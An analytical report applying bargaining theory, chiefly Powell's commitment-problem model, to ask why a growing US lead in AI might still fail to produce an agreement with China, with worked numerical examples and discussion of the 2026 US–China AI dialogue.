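# Why a clear and growing AI lead may still not produce a deal: the commitment problem

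## Why do some expect a clear AI lead to make an agreement possible?

In bargaining theory, a commitment problem arises when two sides would both gain from an agreement, but both know that at least one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why states fight wars that leave both of them worse off than a settlement would have. Several writers on AI argue that the United States should first build an indisputable lead in AI and then offer China a deal. The commitment problem is the main reason to doubt that China would sign.

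In this report, the leader is the state that is ahead in AI and expects to pull further ahead, and the trailing state is the one that is behind and expects to fall further behind. In late 2026 the United States is the leader and China is the trailing state.

### The lead-first argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case most directly in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thinks the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". By then their governments would know that they could not win, so "their only option is to come to the table". The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and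 a nonproliferation regime, a set of rules that stops the most dangerous AI from spreading. Aschenbrenner also wants to make the offer to avoid a standoff in which the losing side tries to sabotage Western AI projects while it still can.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a coalition of democracies with a clear lead in powerful AI could get its adversaries to accept a deal. He proposed this "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The democracies would gain their lead by securing their supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from their adversaries. They would use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, which they would offer to more and more countries in exchange for support. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program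 of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would find themselves isolated and eventually "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". They would give up competing, and in return they would get the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hopes the result could be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He restated the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where the coalition makes membership as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside clear.

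Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper on the rivalry with China, makes a more modest claim. Anthropic thinks the prospects for productive engagement are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It mostly means talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, though it also expects a commanding lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. It describes no grand bargain, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. Aschenbrenner's offer would come only once one side has plainly won, and if Anthropic is right, that moment may never come in a form that both governments recognize.

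Amodei runs Anthropic, so two of these three voices count as one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the Chinese labs that it wants export controls to hold back. The agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty negotiated while the two sides are close would fall apart. If a few months' lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one state to get its way against all others and keep that position, each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat and would fear that the other will cheat first. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash program on either side could not have overwhelmed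 the other. Two AI powers in a close race would not have that protection.

A wide lead gives the leader, at least, a margin of safety. A rival two years behind can cheat for some months without overtaking it, so the leader can accept imperfect inspections. The leader also has room to slow down. Aschenbrenner imagines it "cashing in" part of its lead by, for example, taking six months during the fastest progress to check that its systems are safe. Amodei similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that keeping chips from autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. He sees no way to persuade authoritarian governments to agree to stop, because nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

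All of this protects the leader against a rival that cheats. None of it protects the rival against the leader.

The argument also depends on an AI lead bringing a large military advantage. Aschenbrenner compares this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours with no real advantage in numbers. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. He thinks such a lead would probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent, with better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to disable the weapons. Amodei compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen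 facing American Marines of the Second World War. He is less sure about nuclear weapons, but says that relying on the deterrent would be too great a risk. These forecasts come from people who expect very fast progress, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow things down.

### Why costly conflict leaves room for a deal

The lead-first argument rests on a standard result about bargaining, best known from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The puzzle is why they sometimes fail to reach one.

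For example, suppose two states deal with each other only once, and everything at stake between them is worth 100. A conflict would destroy a fifth of that, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The leader would win with probability 0.6, so it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from fighting, and the trailing state can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. The leader will accept any settlement that gives it more than 48. The trailing state will accept any settlement that gives it more than 32, which leaves less than 68 for the leader. Any settlement that gives the leader between 48 and 68 is therefore better for both than conflict.

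The width of that range, 20, equals the amount the conflict would have destroyed. This is the bargaining surplus, which the two sides save between them by not fighting. In general, if the leader prevails with probability *p* and conflict destroys a fraction *c*, the leader's share must lie between *p*(1 − *c*) and *p*(1 − *c*) + *c*.

Amodei's carrot would make a deal worth more. Suppose a deal also opened up trade and medical advances that raised the total from 100 to 120. Conflict would still leave only 80, so the two sides would have 40 to divide instead of 20. This is a strength of the lead-first argument, which combines a threat to the rival with an offer to enlarge what there is to share. A larger total makes agreement easier under almost any theory of bargaining.

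If a deal both sides prefer nearly always exists, something must keep them from seeing it. One of Fearon's answers is the information problem, in which each side has private knowledge of its own strength or resolve and reason to mislead the other about it. In the same example, suppose a secret weapons program leads the trailing state to believe its chance of winning is 0.7, not 0.4. It now expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 from a conflict, while the leader still wants at least 48. Together they demand 104 out of 100, so no split satisfies both. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25.

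Rival states could in principle tell each other how strong they are, but each has reasons not to. A state that looks stronger gets better terms, so both have a motive to exaggerate, and each discounts the other's claims. Proving a capability can also destroy its value. If a government proves it can break into a rival's networks by revealing the flaw it would use, the rival learns what to repair. An AI developer that opened its best methods to inspection would help its competitor copy them.

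A lead that everyone can see removes much of this problem. If both governments look at the same evidence and both put the leader's chance at about 0.6, the range from 48 to 68 reappears. Wars do sometimes start because the weaker side misjudges its position, so the expectation that rivals will "come to the table" is partly right and deserves more credit than critics of the strategy tend to give it.

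However, model performance is only a partial guide to who would win. Both sides might agree that American models write better software and still disagree about whether those models could find a submarine. A visible gap in AI therefore reduces disagreement about relative strength but doesn't necessarily end it.

Seeing the lead clearly also has no effect on the size of the surplus. A stronger leader simply moves the range in its own favor:

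| Leader's chance of prevailing | What conflict destroys | Leader expects from conflict | Trailing state expects from conflict | Leader's share in a deal both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 96 | 2 | 96 to 98 |

The bottom row comes closest to what Aschenbrenner predicts, a leader that could disarm its rival without significant casualties. A deal is still possible there, but it leaves the trailing state between 2 and 4, because a leader that can win so easily gains almost nothing by settling. Aschenbrenner's terms are much more generous. The leader would be giving up things it could take, so the trailing state would have reason to doubt that the terms would last.

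### The promise that has to be kept later

The objection is that the leader must keep its side of the bargain later, when it is stronger than when it signed, and no court above the two governments can make it do so. The trailing state would hold back its own AI program now in exchange for a guarantee of noninterference that would only matter years later. By then the leader could rewrite the terms, and the trailing state would have given up the means to resist.

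In the earlier example, the two sides could settle on 55 for the leader and 45 for the trailing state while the leader's chance of winning a conflict is 0.6. If AI raises that chance to 0.9 some years later, the leader can expect 72 from a conflict, so 55 no longer satisfies it. It can demand at least 72, which leaves the trailing state with 28 or less. Both governments could foresee this when they signed, even if they kept no secrets from each other and agreed about who was ahead. This is the commitment problem, and better information does not remove it. If anything, certainty about the future makes the trailing state more aware of its position.

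The commitment problem can arise even if the officials who make the promise are sincere. Their successors, who made no promise, will inherit the stronger position and may find new reasons to use it.

A large lead can support a lasting deal if it is not growing. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a conflict is 0.9 today and will still be 0.9 in ten years. A settlement that gives the leader 80 and the trailing state 20 is harsh on the trailing state, but it lasts because in any year both would expect less from fighting, 72 for the leader and 8 for the trailing state. Large, constant inequalities between states are common, and most of them do not end in war. An expected change in power threatens the deal, because terms that match the balance of power today will not match it tomorrow. Even then, a big enough concession now might make up for worse terms later. The political scientist Robert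 Powell worked out how quickly power must shift for no concession to be enough.

People who want to build a lead before seeking an agreement expect that lead to grow. In the future that Anthropic hopes for, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and the country in front becomes very hard to catch. Aschenbrenner expects a limited window before someone pulls away for good. These forecasts make the case for getting ahead more urgent, but the commitment problem objection also depends on the lead growing.

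A state that has truly lost may still accept a promise that nobody can enforce, because it has no better alternative. The commitment problem therefore seems to matter only while the trailing state can still do something about its decline. But that state is likely to see that it will lose before it has lost the power to act, and during that period sabotage or even war may look better than signing. Aschenbrenner himself worries about last-ditch attacks, which implies that this period exists. His offer would have to arrive during it, when the lead is clear but not yet overwhelming, and this is when the guarantee is hardest to believe.

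Some of what Amodei has written would make an agreement even harder to reach. He does not promise noninterference in the way that Aschenbrenner does. In his 2024 essay, democratic governments use superior AI to win an information war, and dissidents carry AI tools that their rulers cannot block. In his January 2026 essay, he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to disrupt autocracies from within, and he floats the stronger position that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. His coalition of June 2026 leaves each member full authority over its own affairs but requires members to reject AI-powered repression. One executive's essays are not American policy, but a Chinese official who read them would have some grounds for thinking that the country leading in AI planned to revisit the Communist Party's rule.

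Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, makes a different objection to the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West pursues it, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks neither side would win, because developers are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. He would have each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, press ahead with AI that people can control, and hold back the rest. Even if he is wrong about control, the race he predicts is a problem for the lead-first plan. The United States cannot pursue a decisive lead without revealing this to China, and China's response affects whether the lead ever becomes clear.

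### The gap and the talks in late 2026

The American lead does not yet meet the advocates' own standard for making the offer. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. Aschenbrenner had in mind a healthy lead of about two years, and thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Several months is closer to the tight race in which he expects treaties to fail.

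The gap in compute, the advanced chips that companies need to train and run AI, is much larger. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027, according to an analysis of the two companies' plans that Anthropic cites. Anthropic says Chinese models stay close anyway because Chinese labs smuggle in American chips, rent data centers abroad, and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique known as distillation. If the United States and its allies stop these practices, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. This forecast comes from a company that is arguing for policies to stop them. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill against the renting of chips abroad, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

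Some people in China already describe the gap as large or growing. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese labs have said they worry that a compute shortage will leave them further behind. In April, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. But Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private, and Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general release. As both sides withhold more, it gets harder for either government to measure the gap.

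During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They scheduled the next round of talks for November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese State Council's version of the same sentence uses "AI".

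Both measures pass information between the governments, but they do not limit what either country may build or give China any assurance about how the United States would use a longer lead.

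## Why can a lead that everyone sees still leave no deal?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on the size of the AI gap, how fast it would grow and what a conflict would cost, they might still not reach a deal. The leader might be unable to make a believable offer as good as what the trailing state could get by acting first. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) sets out the conditions under which this happens.

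Powell deliberately left private information out of his model. Disagreement about strength can explain how a war starts, but he thought it was a poor explanation for why many wars last so long. After a few years of civil war, fighters usually know their enemy's capabilities and resolve quite well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also pointed to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

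### The most a leader can credibly offer

In the earlier example, the two states dealt with each other only once. Powell shows that in that case a fully informed state always does better by conceding whatever its opponent could win by fighting, because it keeps what the fighting would have destroyed. But rivals deal with each other year after year, so Powell has them divide benefits worth 1 in each period.

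In each period, the two states can split that period's benefits, but they cannot commit to later splits. Either state can also use force, which destroys a fraction *c* of the whole stream of benefits and gives the winner the rest permanently. The discount factor δ is how much a state values the next period relative to this one, so the stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ) periods of benefits, or 20 when δ is 0.95.

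The leader would win a conflict with probability *p* today and *p* + Δ from the next period on. If the trailing state acts now, it wins with probability 1 − *p* and keeps what survives, which gives it an average of (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) in every period.

If the trailing state waits, it faces a stronger leader. From the next period on, the leader could use force to secure (*p* + Δ)(1 − *c*) per period, so it will never settle for less, whatever it promised earlier. The trailing state can therefore count on at most the remainder, 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *c*), in each later period. Beyond that, the leader can offer only today's benefits, which it can hand over in full before its position improves.

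The most the leader can credibly offer the trailing state is everything in dispute today, plus whatever the leader could not take by force later. If the trailing state can get more than that by acting now, no deal will hold.

Powell turns this into a general condition. Let *L*₀ be the total value of what the leader could secure by force today, *L*₁ what it could secure by force next period, and *T*₀ what the trailing state could secure by force today. The trailing state refuses every credible offer when

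*T*₀ > 1 + δ(*B* − *L*₁).

The whole stream equals today's benefits plus the discounted rest, so *B* = 1 + δ*B*. Substituting this and subtracting *L*₀ from both sides gives

δ*L*₁ − *L*₀ > *B* − (*L*₀ + *T*₀).

The left side is how much the leader's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. No deal holds when the leader's power grows by more than this surplus in one period.

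For very patient states, with δ close to 1, the condition becomes much simpler:

Δ(1 − *c*) > *c*.

The trailing state refuses if waiting would cost it more than fighting would destroy.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrations, not Powell's figures or estimates of the rivalry between the United States and China.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning a conflict is 0.6 now and 0.9 from the next period on, and conflict destroys a fifth of the value at stake, which is 1 per period. If the trailing state fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 per period. If it waits, the leader will be able to secure 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per period by force, which leaves the trailing state at most 0.28.

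With δ at 0.95, the first period accounts for 5 percent of the value of the whole future. If the leader hands over everything in that period, the deal is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.28 = 0.316 per period on average. That is less than 0.32, so the trailing state refuses even this offer. With δ at 0.90, the first period counts for twice as much and the deal is worth 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.28 = 0.352, so the trailing state accepts. It refuses when δ is above about 0.94.

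Patience makes a deal harder to reach here, though it usually helps states cooperate because a patient state cares about keeping a good relationship going. The more weight the trailing state gives to the future, the less one very good period can make up for all the worse ones that follow.

The refusal is wasteful, because a permanent split of 0.60 for the leader and 0.40 for the trailing state would leave both better off than conflict would. But nothing could make the leader keep to that split after the shift.

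If the leader's chance were 0.9 throughout, as in the earlier case of a steady lead, acting now would be worth only 0.08 to the trailing state, while a deal could credibly leave it as much as 0.28 in every period.

The two cases are identical from the second period on, when the leader has a 0.9 chance of winning and the trailing state can get at most 0.28. They differ in how much the trailing state gives up by waiting. A state that has already fallen far behind has little to gain from fighting, but a state that is about to fall behind can still get 0.32 by fighting and will soon lose that option.

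The figure of 0.28 is also the most that the trailing state could hope for, because it assumes that after the shift the leader takes only what it could have won by force and leaves the trailing state the entire bargaining surplus. In Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the rising side instead makes all the offers, and the other side can only accept or fight. The trailing state then gets 0.08 per period after the shift, and the best deal at a δ of 0.95 is worth 0.126. The trailing state does better to refuse once δ reaches about 0.74, rather than 0.94. If the two sides split the later surplus evenly, the threshold is about 0.83. If the leader sets all the later terms, any lasting growth in its lead will make a sufficiently patient trailing state refuse.

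A state with a large and growing lead would probably set most of the later terms. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect the leading side to design the settlement. If so, 0.94 understates the problem.

The carrot in Amodei's plan changes these numbers substantially. Suppose, as before, that a deal raises the total by a fifth and that the two sides lose this gain if they fight. Force would still bring the leader only 0.72, so the trailing state could keep up to 0.48 after the shift. At a δ of 0.95, the best deal is now worth 0.516 to the trailing state, well above 0.32. But if the leader sets the later terms, the trailing state still gets only 0.08 per period after the shift, and the deal is worth 0.136 to it. So the carrot can make a deal possible, but only if the trailing state believes that it will still get a share of the gains once it is weak.

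### How large must the shift be?

For patient states, the smallest shift that rules out every deal under Powell's condition is *c*/(1 − *c*). The table shows this threshold for several costs of conflict. The last column covers a leader that starts with a 0.6 chance of winning.

| Share of benefits that conflict destroys | Shift that rules out a deal | Chance the leader would have to exceed, starting from 0.6 |
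|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 5 points | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | more than 11 points | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | more than 25 points | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | more than 43 points | not possible |
| 0.50 | more than 100 points | not possible |

If conflict would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in power can meet Powell's condition, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy that much. So if two nuclear powers expect any attack to lead to a full exchange, the condition gives them no reason to fight over a growing lead. The problem becomes serious when the trailing state believes it can act without destroying much. If it expects an act of sabotage to settle the contest and destroy only 5 percent of the benefits, a shift of 6 points is enough to meet the condition.

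These thresholds apply when the trailing state makes the offers, as in Powell's infinite-horizon model, and so keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. A trailing state with less bargaining power would keep less of those savings and would refuse a deal after smaller shifts.

A leader that is already very strong has less room to grow. If conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits, a leader that starts at 0.75 or above cannot gain the necessary 25 points. Debs (2024) makes a related point in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*. For a given shift and surplus, Powell's condition is easier to meet when the rising state starts out weak, because the declining state then has more to gain from fighting early. This supports the case for building the lead first. If the United States could get far enough ahead before China reacted, the most dangerous stage would already be over.

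But a stronger leader might also win with less destruction. A leader that starts at 0.9 can still rise to 0.96, which is enough to rule out a deal if conflict would destroy only 5 percent.

Powell doubts that shifts this large are common. In his later chapter, he says the need for such large shifts may look suspicious because states choose how much to spend on arms. A state that sees its rival growing can move money from consumption to the military and offset part of the change. He leaves open how much shifting power matters in practice.

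For most rivalries that is a good reason for caution. It is a weaker one for AI, at least if the advocates of an early lead are right about the technology. Aschenbrenner and Amodei forecast the kind of large, fast shift that Powell found hard to imagine, and keeping chips from the rival would make it harder for the rival to offset the shift by spending more. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. People who expect slower progress have less reason to worry about the commitment problem, but also less reason to expect a decisive lead.

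### Why speed leaves so little to pay with

The leader can securely offer only the benefits it hands over before its position improves. If that shift takes three months instead of ten years, the leader has only three months of benefits to give.

If both states discount the future by 5 percent a year and the leader's chance again rises from 0.6 to 0.9, acting now is worth 0.32 per period to the trailing state in every row.

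| Time before the shift | Value of the best credible deal | Value if the leader sets all later terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.289 | 0.092 |
| 1 year | 0.316 | 0.126 |
| 2 years | 0.350 | 0.170 |
| 6 years | 0.471 | 0.324 |

With two years' notice, the leader can offer enough if it can credibly promise to leave the later surplus to the trailing state. If the leader will set the later terms, it needs almost six years' notice. These figures depend on the discount rate, which nobody can measure for a government. A trailing state that discounts by only 1 percent a year would need more than five years of full transfers, even if the leader could credibly promise it the later surplus.

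When change is fast, a deal also depends on how much there is to divide at the time. In Powell's later chapter, the size of the benefits varies from period to period, and the rising side compensates its rival from whatever is available. That compensation is more likely to fall short when the benefits are small.

### When a steady lead is dangerous anyway

The commitment problem can appear even when the lead isn't growing, if striking first brings a large advantage. Powell models this by having each side's chance of winning rise by *f* when it attacks and fall by *f* when the other side does. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power by 2*f*. If the states are patient, no deal holds when 2*f*(1 − *c*) is greater than *c*, the share of the benefits that conflict destroys. If conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits, an *f* of more than 12.5 percentage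 points is enough to prevent a deal. The same problem might arise if either side could disable the other's data centers in a surprise cyberattack, whoever was ahead.

The leader can also come to prefer war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. Powell's example is a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Eisenhower apparently believed that America could deter a Soviet attack, but he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, it might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". In Powell's model, at least one patient state prefers war if the two sides' permanent defense spending takes up a larger share of the benefits than a war would destroy.

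Debs argues that wars between unequal states can also happen because the stronger state hopes to crush its opponent and never have to make concessions again, while the weaker one hopes its enemy will tire. In several of his cases, including the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 and the American wars against Iraq, the stronger side had at least three times the capabilities of the weaker one. Such wars can start even when the gap isn't growing, but in his model at least one side is unsure of the other's capabilities or resolve. His argument is therefore a reason to value a lead that both sides can measure, and is consistent with the claim that a steady, well-understood gap can support a deal.

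### Shifts that are slow but keep going

Powell's condition compares the surplus with the shift in a single period. Taken alone, it suggests that gradual change is safe, because a leader that gains 6 points a year is far below the 25 points needed to meet it when conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits.

Krainin (2015) shows that this is too reassuring. Slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist for long enough. The reason is that the leader's later strength limits what it can promise in all the years before. Suppose that the leader gains 6 points a year for five years and rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and that both sides discount the future by 1 percent a year. Even if the leader gave up everything for all five years, those years would account for only about 5 percent of the value of the whole future. The deal would be worth about 0.315 per period, and the trailing state would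 refuse it. If the same 30 points took ten years, the deal would be worth about 0.349 and it would accept. (This arithmetic is illustrative, like the earlier example.)

Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. If the leader's chance of winning a war will stay at 0.6 for three years and then jump, the trailing state loses nothing by waiting until just before the jump to fight, since it collects its share in the meantime. Several calm years after one country pulls ahead in AI would therefore be weak evidence that the other had accepted its position, particularly if both expected the largest gains to come late.

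### Could the leader borrow against its future?

The argument so far assumes that the leader can pay only out of current benefits. Powell calls this a kind of liquidity constraint and notes that access to capital markets or foreign aid would ease it. A rising state that expects to be rich and powerful could borrow against that future, pay its rival today and repay the lender later.

*War with Sovereign Debt*, by Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, develops this objection. It describes the rising state as illiquid but not insolvent, like a person with no cash and a large inheritance on the way. In the paper's example, the rising state has an even chance of winning a war after the shift, the war costs half of one year's benefits, and benefits are worth 5 percent less for each year they are delayed. The rising state can then guarantee itself the equivalent of about nine years of all the benefits to be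 divided. If it could borrow against all of that, it would have ten times as much to bargain with as Powell's model includes.

In the worked example, a small loan would save the deal. At a δ of 0.95, acting now is worth 6.40 in total to the trailing state and the best credible deal is worth 6.32, so the leader is short by less than a tenth of one period's benefits. But if the leader sets all the later terms, the deal is worth only 2.52, and the leader would have to borrow nearly four periods' worth of everything the two states are competing over. It is hard to imagine who would lend that much if the stakes were the balance of power between the United States and China.

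In Krainin and colleagues' model, borrowing makes war less likely but does not rule it out. Interest can make the loan so expensive that the rising state prefers to fight. Lenders also worry that the borrower will default if its power doesn't grow as expected. As a result, a small chance of a very large shift in power is more dangerous than a large chance of a moderate one, even when the expected shift is the same. Krainin and colleagues suggest that this is why a nuclear weapons program may provoke war more often than purchases of conventional arms. A race to superintelligence looks more like a nuclear program in this respect.

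The loan also has to come from someone outside the rivalry. If China lent the money, it would have to trust a stronger United States to repay it, and China already doubts that kind of promise. Krainin and colleagues show that bringing in other states does not remove the problem when a war could eventually spread to them. They also assume that the rising state never chooses to default. They call this a "stark simplification" and defend it by arguing that the state will want to borrow again. A state that had gained a decisive strategic advantage might care much less about being able to borrow.

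*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), the published version of this work, extends an earlier study of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and finds some evidence that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. That fits the theory, though interest rates and wars can also have common causes. The Great Depression, for example, made borrowing more expensive and destabilized Germany.

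Money may be the wrong thing to offer. China's leaders would give up security and perhaps their own hold on power, and it isn't clear that any sum would make up for that. A payment large enough to tempt them would also help them buy or build the AI that the deal was meant to limit.

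## Does being sure about the future gap help or hurt?

Powell's condition assumes that both governments know today's balance of power, know how far it will shift, and know that the leader will later take whatever its strength allows. Real governments can be sure of some of these but not others, and each kind of certainty affects the chances of a deal differently.

Certainty about today's gap mostly helps, because it keeps the two sides' combined demands from exceeding what there is to divide. Certainty about how the gap will grow helps if the growth will be small and hurts if it will be large. If the trailing state becomes certain of what the leader wants, it may be reassured or decide to fight, depending on what it learns.

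People who expect a clear lead to bring a deal tend not to separate certainty about the present gap from certainty about the future one. Aschenbrenner would make his offer once it is clear that the United States will win, which is a claim about the future as much as the present. If the Chinese government believed that claim, it would know its current position but also what it was about to lose.

### Doubt about how far the gap will grow

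In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub question the assumption that states know how power will shift. In their model, states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversary's past and present capabilities, and keep revising those estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than in models where states know the future. Bas and Schub conclude that older models predict too much war and overstate the danger of a sudden jump in one side's power. Their tests on power shifts and wars between states give the model some support.

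The worked example can show why doubt might have this effect. The probabilities below are illustrative calculations based on Powell's condition, not results from Bas and Schub. As before, the leader's chance of winning is 0.6 now, conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits, δ is 0.95, and the trailing state can get 0.32 per period by acting now. But this time the trailing state thinks the leader's chance will rise to 0.9 with probability *q* and will otherwise stay at 0.6.

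If the shift comes, the trailing state can keep at most 0.28 per period. If it doesn't come, the leader can secure only 0.48 by force, so the trailing state can keep up to 0.52. The leader again hands over everything in the first period, so the best deal is worth

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × [0.28*q* + 0.52(1 − *q*)] = 0.544 − 0.228*q*.

This is less than 0.32 only when *q* is above about 0.98, so a trailing state that is 95 percent sure of the shift would still accept the deal.

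This calculation assumes that the trailing state keeps the whole bargaining surplus later. If the leader sets the later terms instead, the trailing state gets 0.08 per period after a shift and 0.32 without one. The deal is worth 0.354 − 0.228*q* to the trailing state, which refuses if it puts the chance of a shift above about 15 percent. More patient states refuse at a lower chance of a shift. At a δ of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 86 percent if the trailing state keeps the surplus and about 3 percent if the leader sets the terms.

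Doubt helps here only by lowering the average shift the trailing state expects. A 50% chance of a 30-point shift has the same effect as a guaranteed 15-point shift. A trailing state that expects a shift of 30 points, give or take 10, has as much reason to refuse as one that is sure of exactly 30.

Whether a reliable forecast would help depends on what the trailing state already believes. If it thinks the shift is as likely as not, it can either decide on that basis or first find out whether the shift will happen.

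| Who keeps the later surplus | Trailing state refuses if the chance of a shift is above | Chance of refusal if it decides at 50 percent | Chance of refusal if it learns the truth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing state | 98 percent | 0 | 50 percent |
| Both, equally | 57 percent | 0 | 50 percent |
| Leader | 15 percent | 100 percent | 50 percent |

If the trailing state expects reasonable terms later, it accepts a deal when it is unsure whether a shift is coming, but an accurate forecast makes it refuse half the time. If it expects the leader to dictate terms later, uncertainty is enough to make it refuse, and an accurate forecast lets it accept in the half of cases where no shift is coming.

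The bottom row, where the leader sets the later terms, is probably closer to the AI rivalry. In that case, giving Aschenbrenner's forecast more than a 15 percent chance of being right would be enough for China's leaders to refuse a deal.

The effect of better forecasts also depends on how much AI would actually change the balance of power. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the task is extremely complex, nobody could test the plan in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, isolate its systems from outside networks or find other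 ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right and both governments knew it, the trailing state would have much less to fear from waiting, but if Aschenbrenner is right and both knew it, the trailing state would have a reason to act early. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true.

People who advise governments on AI therefore face what Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes as a trap. They can tell policymakers that powerful AI could change the world completely, which might raise the risk of a preventive attack, or they can say little and hope the technology turns out to be stabilizing.

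Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. That would fit the view that doubt restrains states, because a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, while a state trying to stop a rival has to act on a forecast.

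### How long doubt lasts

Doubt may keep the peace only for a while. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong, 2023) studies states that stall talks while they grow stronger. In August 1903, Japan and Russia began negotiating over Manchuria. Russian diplomats kept delaying their replies, blaming bureaucratic procedure, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holiday plans. Japan tolerated this for months, then decided that Russia was using the time to build up its forces, and declared war in 1904.

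In 1915 China stalled in much the same way when Japan presented it with 21 demands. Its foreign minister said he was ill and had his staff serve the Japanese diplomats tea and cigarettes, while other Chinese diplomats looked for support abroad. Japan did not suspect a ploy and kept talking. By May, China had enough Western support to make Japan scale back its demands.

In Dong's model, a state faces an opponent that may or may not be about to grow stronger, and it can't tell whether a delay is deliberate. If it could, a large shift in power would never happen peacefully. Because it can't, the state may tolerate the delay, and the opponent may complete its rise without a war. But every further delay makes it more likely that the opponent is delaying deliberately.

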